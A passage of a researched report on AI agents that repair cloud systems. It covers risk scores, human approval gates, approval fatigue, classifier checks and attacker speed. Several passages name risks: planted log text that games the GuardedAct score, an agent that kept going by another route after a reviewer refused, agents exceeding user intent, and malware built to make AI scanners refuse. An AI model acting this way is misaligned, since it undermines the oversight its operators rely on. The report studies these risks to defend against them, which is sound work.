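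Repairs that score at least 0.6 run automatically, and a person reviews the rest. A restart has an *r* of 0.10. If it has 30% of the largest blast radius, it scores 1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73 and runs. If it has the largest blast radius of all, it scores 0.10 and waits. Rearranging the formula gives the limit for each type:

| Type of repair | *r* | Runs automatically if its blast radius is at most |
|---|---|---|
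| Restart a service | 0.10 | 44% of the largest |
| Drain (move work off a service) | 0.20 | 50% of the largest |
| Shift traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 57% of the largest |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 73% of the largest |
| Return to an earlier configuration | 0.90 | Any size |

The formula is seriously flawed because it lets some irreversible actions run without review. An action that nobody can undo (*r* = 0) scores 0.8, which is enough to skip review, if its blast radius is a fifth of the largest. None of GuardedAct's five types of repair is this drastic, but a company that added deletion to the list would have this problem.

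Rolling back to an earlier configuration always scores at least 0.9, which meets the strictest threshold in the paper, so the rollback runs even if it disrupts every service the company has. The earlier configuration can also be less secure than the current one, for example if it dates from before somebody closed a public bucket.

The score also depends on what else the model suggests. If there is only one candidate, *B* equals *B*max and the score is *r*. A lone restart therefore scores 0.10 and needs approval, even if it would barely affect anyone. Suppose the restart has a blast radius of 2 and the model adds a second candidate, a drain with a blast radius of 10. The restart's score rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82, so it runs without approval, though it is as risky as before. Someone who can plant text in the logs might exploit this by getting the model to suggest an action with a very large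 blast radius alongside the repair they want.

Finally, *B* counts only slow responses and errors. Making a bucket of customer records public causes neither, so it would have a blast radius of zero.

### What the GuardedAct tests showed

Cai and colleagues caused five kinds of failure in a demonstration social network, 100 times each, and compared GuardedAct with simpler methods. "Collateral damage" is the percentage of previously healthy services that got worse after the repair.

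| Method | Recovered within 5 minutes | Collateral damage | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's repairs run immediately | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Model limited to the five types | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35.0% |

Limiting the model to five types of repair by itself removed almost half of the collateral damage, and any company can do that without a simulation or a formula. The rest of the improvement is harder to interpret because GuardedAct sent 35% of actions to human reviewers, who may have contributed to it. The paper doesn't describe what the reviewers did or how their decisions affected the recovery rate.

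Removing the score altogether reduced recovery by 14–20 percentage points, but loosening the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 raised recovery to about 94%. At 0.3, the formula blocks only restarts and drains whose blast radius is close to the maximum. Most of the benefit may therefore come from blocking a few very disruptive repairs, which a much simpler rule could also do. However, loosening the threshold also raised the harm rate to 12%, from less than 4% at the default.

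A better rule would measure blast radius in fixed units, such as the number of customers affected, so that a repair's score didn't depend on which other repairs it was compared with. It would count exposed data as harm. It would also set separate limits for blast radius and reversibility, because multiplying them lets a good value on one offset a terrible value on the other. Multiplying them does sometimes give the right answer, since deleting an empty test bucket is irreversible but harmless, but a company can list such cases as exceptions.

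### Separate limits, and the option of not acting

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a system that comes closer to such a rule. The system can carry out a repair, pass the problem to a person, wait for more evidence, or deliberately do nothing. GuardedAct has only the first two options. The other two are useful for a public bucket because the agent could wait until it has seen more of the access log, and leave the bucket alone if strangers request only the website's images.

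The system estimates three risks for each repair: its blast radius, the chance that a rollback would fail or be slow, and the system's uncertainty about the outcome. It measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of five separately trained models differ. The system rejects any repair that exceeds the limit on even one of these risks. It then carries out the best remaining repair if that seems better than asking a person.

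In one test, the payment service lost part of its network connection. A restart looked like the most suitable repair, but its irreversibility score of 0.59 exceeded the limit of 0.55. The system rejected it and drained the service's connections instead, which solved the problem in 52 seconds. GuardedAct's formula would also have sent this restart for review if those were the only two candidates. But if there had been a third candidate with about twice the restart's blast radius, the restart would have scored 0.69 and run. With separate limits, adding that candidate would not change the decision to reject the restart.

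Dai and colleagues tested the system on a demonstration train-booking application with 41 services and 11 kinds of fault. They call a repair false if it fails or makes matters worse.

| Method | Problems solved | False repairs | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model without risk checks | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Full system | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

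The system made 39% fewer false repairs than the fixed rules but solved only slightly more problems, and that count includes problems solved by people. Almost any method would make false repairs less often if it sent more than a third of cases to people. In a fairer comparison, where every method was adjusted to send about 34% of cases to people, the system made false repairs 11.4% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the best method that used a single combined risk measure. Separate limits and better-chosen referrals seem to help, but by much less than 39%.

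The operator can set a target for false repairs, which the paper calls "a hard operational requirement". The target here was 10%, but the result was 11.2%, and a target of 5% gave 7.8%. Lowering the target reduced false repairs but did not guarantee the target rate, so a company should measure the rate it actually gets.

The reversibility estimate also covers only how easily an action can be undone, because the system learns it from records of whether past rollbacks succeeded and how long they took. A firewall change would score very well if the old rule could be restored reliably and quickly, even if the shop lost many orders in the meantime. The tests judged each repair after 60 seconds, far too soon to notice a broken yearly job.

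### Finding the right cause and choosing the wrong repair

An agent that has correctly identified the cause of a problem still needs protection against its own mistakes. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that a correct diagnosis often doesn't lead to a correct repair. They gave ten automated methods, nine of them using language models, a running application to look after while about 60 faults appeared in one hour, often several at once. Each fault lasted four to twelve minutes.

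The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and locating causes. It named both the faulty service and the exact cause for 49% of faults. No method repaired more than 2.4% of faults in time. Most methods changed a faulty service in more than half of their actions, but the remedy they applied usually didn't fix it.

One fault was a reference to a bad software image, which an engineer would fix by rolling back to the previous version. The coding agent Claude Code identified the affected service, then made two configuration changes that didn't help and tried a third that the safety rules blocked. It chose the correct rollback only two minutes before the fault was due to end, too late for the repair to take effect.

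These conditions were deliberately harsh, and the test used inexpensive models. When there were only five faults, each lasting until the end of the run, one of the same agents repaired half of them. Tian and colleagues cite another benchmark, in which leading agents fixed up to 78.5% of problems presented one at a time. The very low repair rate is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would handle a single alert.

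The wrong repairs could also do more harm than making no repairs. With one method, users had about 50% more failed or slow requests than when nobody intervened, and 47% of its actions were on services that had no fault at the time. The comparison is rough, because results for an agent that took no action still differed from the baseline by 7%.

Each wrong repair an agent tries changes the system. Claude Code made two ineffective configuration changes before the correct one. If nobody reverses such changes, they may cause trouble later, and they make it harder to tell which change worked. An agent with permission to retry should therefore undo each failed attempt before starting the next. It also needs a limit on attempts. STRATUS allowed nine retries, which is reasonable in a simulation, but each failed attempt on a live payment service could lose real orders.

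## When a person's approval is a real check

GuardedAct and the system that Dai and colleagues tested both send more than a third of their decisions to a person. Companies that run AI agents rely on approval too. Faye (2026) reports on a survey of 25 technology and security leaders in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*. None of the 19 with agents in production let them take high-risk actions without human involvement, yet only four of the 25 had tested how they would handle an incident involving AI. Approval protects these companies only if the person approving would notice a bad action.

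### What a reviewer needs

A review gate is a point where an action waits until a person approves or rejects it. The gate ensures that someone responds, but not that they review the action carefully. KubeDojo's *Trust Boundaries for Infrastructure AI Use*, a lesson for engineers who run Kubernetes, contrasts two meanings of "human in the loop". The weak meaning is that somebody glanced at the change, while the strong one is that somebody reviewed the evidence, understood the change, checked its blast radius and accepted responsibility.

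Approval works as a check on errors if five things are true:

1. The reviewer sees the evidence for the change.
2. The reviewer understands what the change would do.
3. The reviewer has enough time.
4. The reviewer can refuse without penalty.
5. The reviewer would notice an error if there were one.

Suppose an agent asks a busy engineer to approve blocking public access to a bucket called "assets-prod-2". The command is common and looks like a security improvement. The request doesn't show what the bucket holds, or that the company's website loads its pictures from there. The engineer clicks "Approve" after five seconds, and the log records the same approval as it would after twenty minutes of checking.

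*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents with AI agents. In 80 of the 105, actions went through without an approval prompt, because some users would rather accept the risk than answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

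Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. An engineer who reads every line of a Terraform file may still approve a command that changes the running system without checking the command closely.

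Time pressure can also undo good habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use coding agents at work. One said that, with three hours to deliver something, they read none of the agent's output and shipped it once a test passed.

Refusing can also be inconvenient for the reviewer, even if no manager objects, because the work stops and somebody has to find another way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A company creates the same bias if it lets engineers approve with one click but asks for a written explanation when they refuse.

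### Anthropic's test of approval by click

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this kind of approval. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to require users' approval for many file edits and commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most plans. In this mode, a model called a classifier checks each proposed action and decides whether to block it.

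To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no harm.

The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other figures in this table follow by subtraction:

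| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, they would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier stopped alone. All the time the testers spent on requests would have added about half a percentage point of protection.

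Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers' loss of attention under repeated requests is usually called approval fatigue.

Anthropic's data on ordinary use are consistent with this. Users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Sixty-two percent of users have used a mode that bypasses approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode.

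By itself, the 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. Most requests are harmless, so a perfect reviewer might approve 97% of them too. The experiment is more informative because every tester faced one request with a known right answer.

Salerno and colleagues also surveyed developers, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their own diligence, so the real figures may be worse.

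### How far the experiment applies

The testers had little reason to care whether the command did damage, because the environment wasn't theirs. That could have affected the result a great deal. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice even when it is wrong. Much of the strong evidence for this bias came from paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in their tasks. Studies of experts doing their usual work found much weaker bias or none. An engineer guarding a company's own payment system would probably catch more than 13.6%, though we can't tell from the experiment how much more.

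Anthropic examined real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged, looking for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

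Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison. The commands were "clearly dangerous", which probably made the test easier for a classifier than subtle mistakes would have. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the published results don't include how many harmless commands this one would have blocked in the same sessions.

Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fills part of that gap. The version tested there blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

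Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safer, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results and points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. That rate may be tolerable for a developer's test files, but it would be reckless to rely on that classifier alone to protect a production database.

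Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would cover many cloud repairs. The experiment shows that a stream of quick approvals is a poor check, but it didn't test an engineer who takes time to review one proposed repair and the evidence for it.

### When the agent says that nothing is wrong

Security analysts resemble cloud teams more than the testers do. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested 167 analysts on emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Each analyst classified 25 emails as malicious or not. One group saw a Microsoft AI agent's verdict with a short explanation, and another worked without AI. Bono planted two wrong verdicts in each analyst's queue, each with a plausible explanation.

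The table gives the share of answers that matched the agent's verdict. The analysts without AI never saw the verdict, so their figures show how often people reach the same answer by themselves.

| Agent's verdict | With the agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

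The analysts did not simply accept the agent's alarms. The small differences in the first two rows could be chance, and analysts with the agent spent more time on malicious emails. But they trusted the agent when it cleared an email, and when it wrongly cleared a malicious one, they missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI.

They had some reason to trust it. Bono had told them that "not malicious" verdicts were right about 95% of the time and "malicious" ones about 80%. Following the more reliable verdict more often was sensible and helped them clear more of the harmless emails, but it also made them poor at catching the remaining errors.

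Bono concludes that analysts should review only the emails the agent calls malicious, because reviewing the rest adds little. This saves a lot of time, but nobody looks for the threats the agent missed. A similar miss in cloud security would be an agent closing a finding because it mistakenly classifies a public bucket of customer records as intentionally public. A company that lets its agent close findings should have people judge a sample of them without seeing the agent's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on AI advice when they have to decide before seeing it.

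Agreement alone is hard to interpret. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports that analysts in a live security centre reused an AI assistant's output in more than 90% of their closing reports. That could be because the assistant was very good or because the analysts had stopped checking.

The choice of reviewer also matters. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the United States Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public. Specialists also follow wrong advice sometimes, as Bono's analysts did, but employees are not all equally good reviewers.

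### The argument for approving every change

Many companies reason that a person must approve every change because people catch errors. (A legal duty of oversight would be a separate reason.) The argument needs four premises:

1. AI tools sometimes propose harmful changes.
2. A person who has to approve every change will notice the harmful ones.
3. A person who notices a harmful change will reject it.
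4. No other check would catch the harmful changes as well.

The first premise is true, as the deceptive fixes in *TerraProbe* show. The second is doubtful, and more so as the number of changes grows. A person who could review five changes carefully may review none of them carefully when they arrive among two hundred. Requiring approval for every change therefore undermines the purpose of approval.

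The third premise is usually true, but less so when there is a deadline or the procedure for refusing is awkward. Whether the fourth is true depends on the type of error. A classifier did far better than people at spotting dangerous commands, and an admission rule can block a deletion every time. But neither can determine whether a customer expects to download files from a bucket if nobody has written that down.

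Evidence from infrastructure projects also gives little reason to think that approval means careful review. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied 349,156 pull requests to public projects. The typical agent-written request changed 250 to 300 lines, about four times as many as a human one. Where developers submitted agents' work under their own names, projects accepted 87% of the requests, compared with 79% of human ones. Within the same project, however, agents' requests were accepted slightly less often than human ones. The study didn't measure how carefully reviewers read the requests, so these rates can't show whether projects accepted them because the changes were good or because the review was lax.

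### Whether the problem is review or the number of requests

Defenders of human review can reply that Anthropic's experiment is evidence against frequent approval requests, and that people review much better when they have less to read and can understand it. Two smaller experiments support this.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise an AI assistant through a short simulation of one day. The assistant asked permission in plain language before each of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the user's instructions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, on one of four approval screens.

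| Experiment | What reviewers faced | Bad actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command in a coding session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 12 requests with a short description | 45.0% |
| Yan | 18 requests in plain language | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 12 requests with the evidence organised by consequence | 75.8% |

The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks were so different. Bad actions were also far more common in the two smaller experiments, and people look harder for errors when they keep finding them. An engineer reviewing a good repair tool would rarely find errors, so the conditions would be closer to Anthropic's in that respect.

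Yan also tested a second group, for whom a model approved routine actions. This cut the number of requests from 18 to 10, but shortening an already short list did not help. These people refused only 54% of the overreaching actions.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about, so they stopped only 40% of the overreach. Yan did not randomly assign all of the group's members, which makes the comparison less secure, but the result is still a useful warning against requiring a person's approval for every kind of action, because that leaves the decisions for a busy engineer to make later.

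Users rejected 3% of single actions and 39% of plans, which shows that they engage with plans. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because they found an error. The reply is still mostly right that people can be useful reviewers under good conditions, but a company has to create those conditions and test whether they work.

### Designing a gate worth having

Reviewers' attention is limited, so a company should first remove the requests that don't need it. Permissions and admission rules can block the actions an agent should never take, and automated tests can clear small, reversible repairs that have a good record. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took a median of 33 seconds per request with the best screen. At that pace, an engineer would need almost two hours to review 200 requests. If only six requests needed review, the engineer could spend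 about twenty minutes on each in the same time.

The findings from Barrak and colleagues suggest keeping a person's approval for extensions to existing infrastructure, migrations and removals. About 24% of agent-written changes that extended existing infrastructure also broadened permissions. Roughly a quarter of migrations and removals could have destroyed stored data, although the labels behind that figure are less reliable. Changes to ordinary settings carried these risks less often.

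The reviewer should judge the whole repair, because each command can look harmless on its own. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send the report. The recipient and the action are both permitted, but the two steps together would give the auditor data the user had ruled out sending. In a cloud account, an agent might copy customer records into a website's bucket and later ask to make that bucket public. An engineer who sees only the last request would probably approve it.

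The best screen tested shows the user's original restriction, the exact action, a short statement of the combined effect, and links to the evidence. A separate program records what happened, so the screen doesn't depend on the agent's description of its own work. Reviewers approved 24% of unsafe requests with this screen, 33% with a plain list of the same facts, and 55% with a short description. Most of the benefit therefore came from providing the facts, and the further gain from organising them could be due to chance. The best screen did no better than the list when the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

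A better display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display made people more confident and helped them find errors faster, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A company should therefore judge an approval screen by the errors people catch with it.

For infrastructure, the reviewer needs a readable difference between the old and new settings, and a dry run of the change. KubeDojo recommends both for Kubernetes, and Terraform's plan does a similar job. Large changes should arrive in parts that a person can read. For the public bucket, a good request would fit on one page:

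- **Change:** public access goes from on to off, and a dry run shows no other changes.
- **Contents:** 4,200 image files, with the ones that strangers request most often.
- **Intent:** the owner's recorded reason for public access, or a note that there isn't one.
- **If the repair is wrong:** pictures disappear from the website until someone restores the setting, which takes about a minute.
- **Limits of the approval:** it covers this bucket and this setting, and it expires in 24 hours or as soon as the bucket changes.

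The action a person approves and the action that runs can differ. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that some developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it then does. The software that applies the repair should compare it with the approved version and request approval again if anything is different. Approvals should also expire, because a website may start using a storage bucket between an approval on Friday and the repair on Monday.

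One approval should not count as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic found that its classifier made this mistake, and Salerno and colleagues warn that a run of approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of a real preference.

A reviewer should be able to specify whether a rejection covers one command ("don't use this method") or the whole aim ("leave this bucket public"). One developer interviewed for a study refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by another route.

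### Testing the reviewers

A company can plant errors to measure whether its reviewers notice them. Anthropic's swapped request and Bono's false verdicts are both good models. The company adds a harmful proposal to the ordinary queue and makes sure that approving it has no effect. It should tell reviewers that such tests exist, but not when to expect them. It should not run the tests during real emergencies.

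The planted errors should resemble the tool's likely mistakes. A command to delete the production database only tests whether the reviewer is paying attention. A proposal to block public access to the bucket that holds the website's images is a better test, because it looks like a sensible repair. Some tests should contain false reassurance, such as a note that a bucket of customer records is public on purpose, because false reassurance misled Bono's analysts far more than false alarms did. The tests should also count how often the reviewer rejects harmless proposals, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

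A few tests can't establish much about one person. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%. Combining results across a team gives a better estimate. If the team catches 45 out of 50, the interval is about 78% to 97%. The team can then see whether its rate falls late in a shift or after many requests, and use that to set a daily limit.

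If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the company should improve the approval requests, send fewer of them, or replace the approval step with another control. Blaming the reviewers is unlikely to help. The company should also avoid rewarding fast approvals, because that would penalise reviewers who stop to check.

Reviewers may lose the skill they need if the agent does all the repairs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of automation weakens the knowledge and alertness that oversight requires. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. Their paper draws mostly on other kinds of automation and doesn't test these measures on cloud teams. Having reviewers make some repairs by hand is still an easy precaution, and planting errors for them to catch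 would show whether their skill is slipping.

### Questions that only people can answer

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products ask for approval while the agent works. They argue that people will remain necessary because no prompt captures everything a user wants.

An engineer may know something the tool doesn't, such as whether anyone outside the company needs certain files. That is a strong reason to consult people, but it doesn't justify asking them to approve every command. Approving a command depends on the engineer's ability to spot danger, which a classifier may do better.

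AI reviewers have a similar weakness when they check agents' instruction files. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such files, over 70% of which received no substantive review. Three AI reviewers found only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns that people had raised in a test set. They noticed problems of form but missed instructions that were false, unnecessary or out of date. A change to these files can alter every later repair, so a person who knows how the team works should review it.

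For the three example findings, the tool can gather the facts and leave one question for a person:

| Finding | What the tool can check | What a person has to answer | Who probably knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bucket | Which files it holds and which ones strangers request | Should these files be public? | The team that owns the bucket |
| Broad access policy | Which permissions the identity has used | Does any rare job need the others? | The team that runs the program |
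| Leaked access key | Which programs use it, and when | Is shutting out an intruder worth interrupting payments? | Whoever is responsible for the payment service |

The approval request has to reach someone who knows why the resource is configured the way it is. A security engineer may understand storage settings well but not know why the marketing team made a folder public two years ago. If that engineer is the only reviewer, they can only guess, as the agent did, whether the folder should stay public.

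The answers about the bucket and the policy are facts that a company can record, with a date for rechecking them, so that people don't have to keep answering the same questions. The question about the key is a choice between two harms, and the right choice may depend on the time of day and the size of the threat. A company can make some of these choices in advance, for example by deciding that it would rather lose an hour of payments than leave an intruder with access to customer records. Otherwise the agent needs to reach someone who can decide quickly, because the intruder can keep using the key while the agent waits for an answer.

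## When waiting for a person costs more than acting

If an agent has to wait four hours for approval to restrict a leaked access key, an intruder has four more hours to use it. But a hasty response can stop a service that customers depend on. Whether the agent should wait depends on how fast attackers move, how much harm a wrong response would do, and whether the reviewer would notice that it was wrong.

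### How fast attackers find exposed keys and systems

Security researchers measure attackers' speed with honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract intruders. Attackers find keys in public code within minutes. Hurley (2023), in *honeypot finds cryptojackers moving fast*, reported that attackers took less than five minutes to find AWS keys that Palo Alto Networks had planted on GitHub and use them to mine cryptocurrency. In Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, an attacker's script reached one key less than ten minutes after it was exposed. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes a smaller experiment, with one decoy deployment over five days, in which attackers tested most of the AWS keys they took within 90 seconds.

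Attackers find new systems almost as quickly. According to Wiz's *Kubernetes Security Report* (2025), a new Kubernetes cluster faces its first attack attempt within 18 minutes on Microsoft's cloud and 28 minutes on AWS. A well-configured cluster should withstand most of these attempts.

APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024) describes a test of decoy storage buckets that held a document containing a leaked login. Visitors from 182 addresses downloaded the document, but only eight of them tried the login. One visitor, using addresses that belonged to a security-testing firm, found a bucket, read the document and tried the login within three minutes.

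Intruders can do damage quickly once they are in. *22 Seconds to Compromise* (Jiminez, 2026) describes an automated attacker that logged in to a decoy machine and planted a back door within 22 seconds. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes a real attack from November 2025 that began with AWS keys in a public bucket.

Criminal groups also cooperate more closely, with one group breaking in and handing access to another that does the damage. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A security team that leaves a minor alert until the afternoon now takes a much bigger risk.

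AI speeds up what attackers do after a break-in, because an agent can search, steal and correct its own errors without an operator. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) reports a case in which agents took thousands of credentials in less than six hours. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an investigation by the security firm Sygnia into a lone attacker who used AI to finish in 72 hours what would normally take weeks. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 1 December that this larger campaign took ten days.

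Such attacks are becoming common. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) counted twenty more incidents that companies disclosed in the three weeks before 23 November.

### Exposed keys that still work after years

Other evidence suggests that many exposed keys are in much less danger. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports that 88% of 10,616 AWS keys that had appeared in public since 2022 still worked when rechecked. Half of the working keys with a readable age were more than five years old. Among the accounts with a visible bill, the median for July 2026 was three cents, so intruders were probably not renting expensive machines in most of them. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found that credentials exposed on websites stay public for 12 months on average.

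These figures understate the danger, because owners are more likely to disable a key after somebody abuses it. The honeypot figures tend to overstate it, because they are often based on the fastest attacker and many come from companies that sell security tools. A key posted on GitHub this morning is probably far more urgent than one in a forgotten dataset, although a scanner may report both in the same words.

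Some attackers also work slowly. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the median time intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, largely because of long-running espionage and North Korean workers hiding their identities. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an AI-run intrusion that lasted 16 days and included a burst of 56 requests in 141 milliseconds. No person could have interrupted that burst, but an engineer who responded within an hour could have prevented much of what came later.

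### When the defender causes the outage

In December 2025, software developers disclosed React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software that let attackers run their own code on a server. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, changed its systems to protect customers, and the change caused an outage that affected about 28% of its web traffic for roughly 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025).

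According to Cyber Daily's *Cloudflare's own goal briefly disrupts more than a quarter* (2025), engineers were increasing how much of each web request Cloudflare's firewall could hold for inspection when they disabled an internal testing tool. That second change reached the whole network without a gradual rollout and triggered a bug in an older part of the system, which began returning errors instead of web pages.

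The engineers were experienced and responding to a real danger. Attackers were using the flaw to install cryptocurrency miners about 48 hours after its disclosure, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026). Still, spreading the second change over an hour would have added little exposure, and the bug would have appeared while it affected few customers. An agent that can change thousands of resources in a minute could repeat Cloudflare's mistake more easily than a person.

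An attacker may also provoke an automatic response on purpose. Suppose someone has a payment service's key but can't steal anything valuable with it. They could use it conspicuously, for example by trying to list every user in the account. If the agent disables any key that is used suspiciously, the attacker can stop payments through the defender's permissions.

Blocking network addresses has a similar weakness. McCarthy and Ramati tracked a campaign that sent almost every request through a different home or internet-provider connection, using more than 220 addresses against one target. An agent that blocked them all would barely slow the attacker but might shut out ordinary customers who share those connections.

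There is little evidence that attackers provoke responses in this way. The nearest example comes from Riley, who describes malware that contained text about biological and nuclear weapons. Google thinks the text was meant to make AI scanners refuse to read the file and so miss the malicious code. That attack would make a defence do nothing, which is easier than making it take a particular harmful action. But planted log entries led agents to make harmful repairs in laboratory tests, so a company shouldn't wait for a publicly reported case before limiting what an automatic response can do.

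### The argument over autonomous defence

*Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) argues for taking AI "off the leash" so that defenders can detect and repair threats at machine speed. Google Cloud also urges organisations to move beyond manual, reactive security as soon as they can. *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities* (Richter, 2026) calls for transparency and verification before AI tools repair vulnerabilities autonomously.

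There are strong reasons to act quickly, but they don't justify having a language model make every repair. A fixed script can disable a key in seconds, and a company can shorten the wait for a person by having an engineer on call.

In *Securing the Leap to Autonomous AI*, Bee (2026), the security chief of the software company TeamViewer, takes a position between the two. Bee would let autonomy grow only as fast as visibility, limits on authority, monitoring, reversibility and accountability. Tools could make routine fixes on their own but would need approval for high-impact actions. Bee would also allow automatic suspension of an AI agent that behaves strangely. Suspension is often safer to automate than repair, because a person can lift a suspension once they understand what happened.

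### Containment and repair

Containment limits an attack without removing the weakness behind it. It is temporary, narrow and reversible, whereas a repair is meant to last. When a software flaw appears, Google Cloud recommends containment in less than 24 hours, using a "virtual patch" that filters out attacks before they reach the flawed program, and a full software update in less than 72 hours.

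| Finding | Containment an agent might apply at once | Repair for a person to review |
|---|---|---|
| Public bucket | Block public access to the folder of customer records | Move the records elsewhere and correct the Terraform file |
| Broad access policy | None, unless someone is misusing the identity | Narrow the policy |
| Leaked access key | Restrict where the key works and what it can do | Give the service a new key and disable the old one |

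Many teams would reasonably let the tool contain an attack automatically but have a person review repairs. Most of the urgency is in stopping the attack, and a wrong containment usually does less damage than a wrong repair. Containment also gives the reviewer time to study the repair.

An action labeled containment can still be unsafe. Cloudflare's changes were meant to block attacks until customers could update their software, but one of them reached the entire network at once. Containment has to be narrow in practice, and a company should test it before an emergency.

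The other danger is that a temporary measure becomes permanent. When AWS detects a leaked key, it can attach a quarantine policy that restricts the key's user. Truffle Security found this policy on 929 of 7,590 users whose leaked keys still worked. For 112 of them, the policy was a version that AWS stopped applying in 2023, so their keys had been in quarantine for about three years or more. Constantin (2026) points out in *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* that the quarantine leaves an intruder plenty of options. Automatic containment should therefore open a repair task with a deadline and alert someone if the deadline passes.

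### A leaked key that a live service uses

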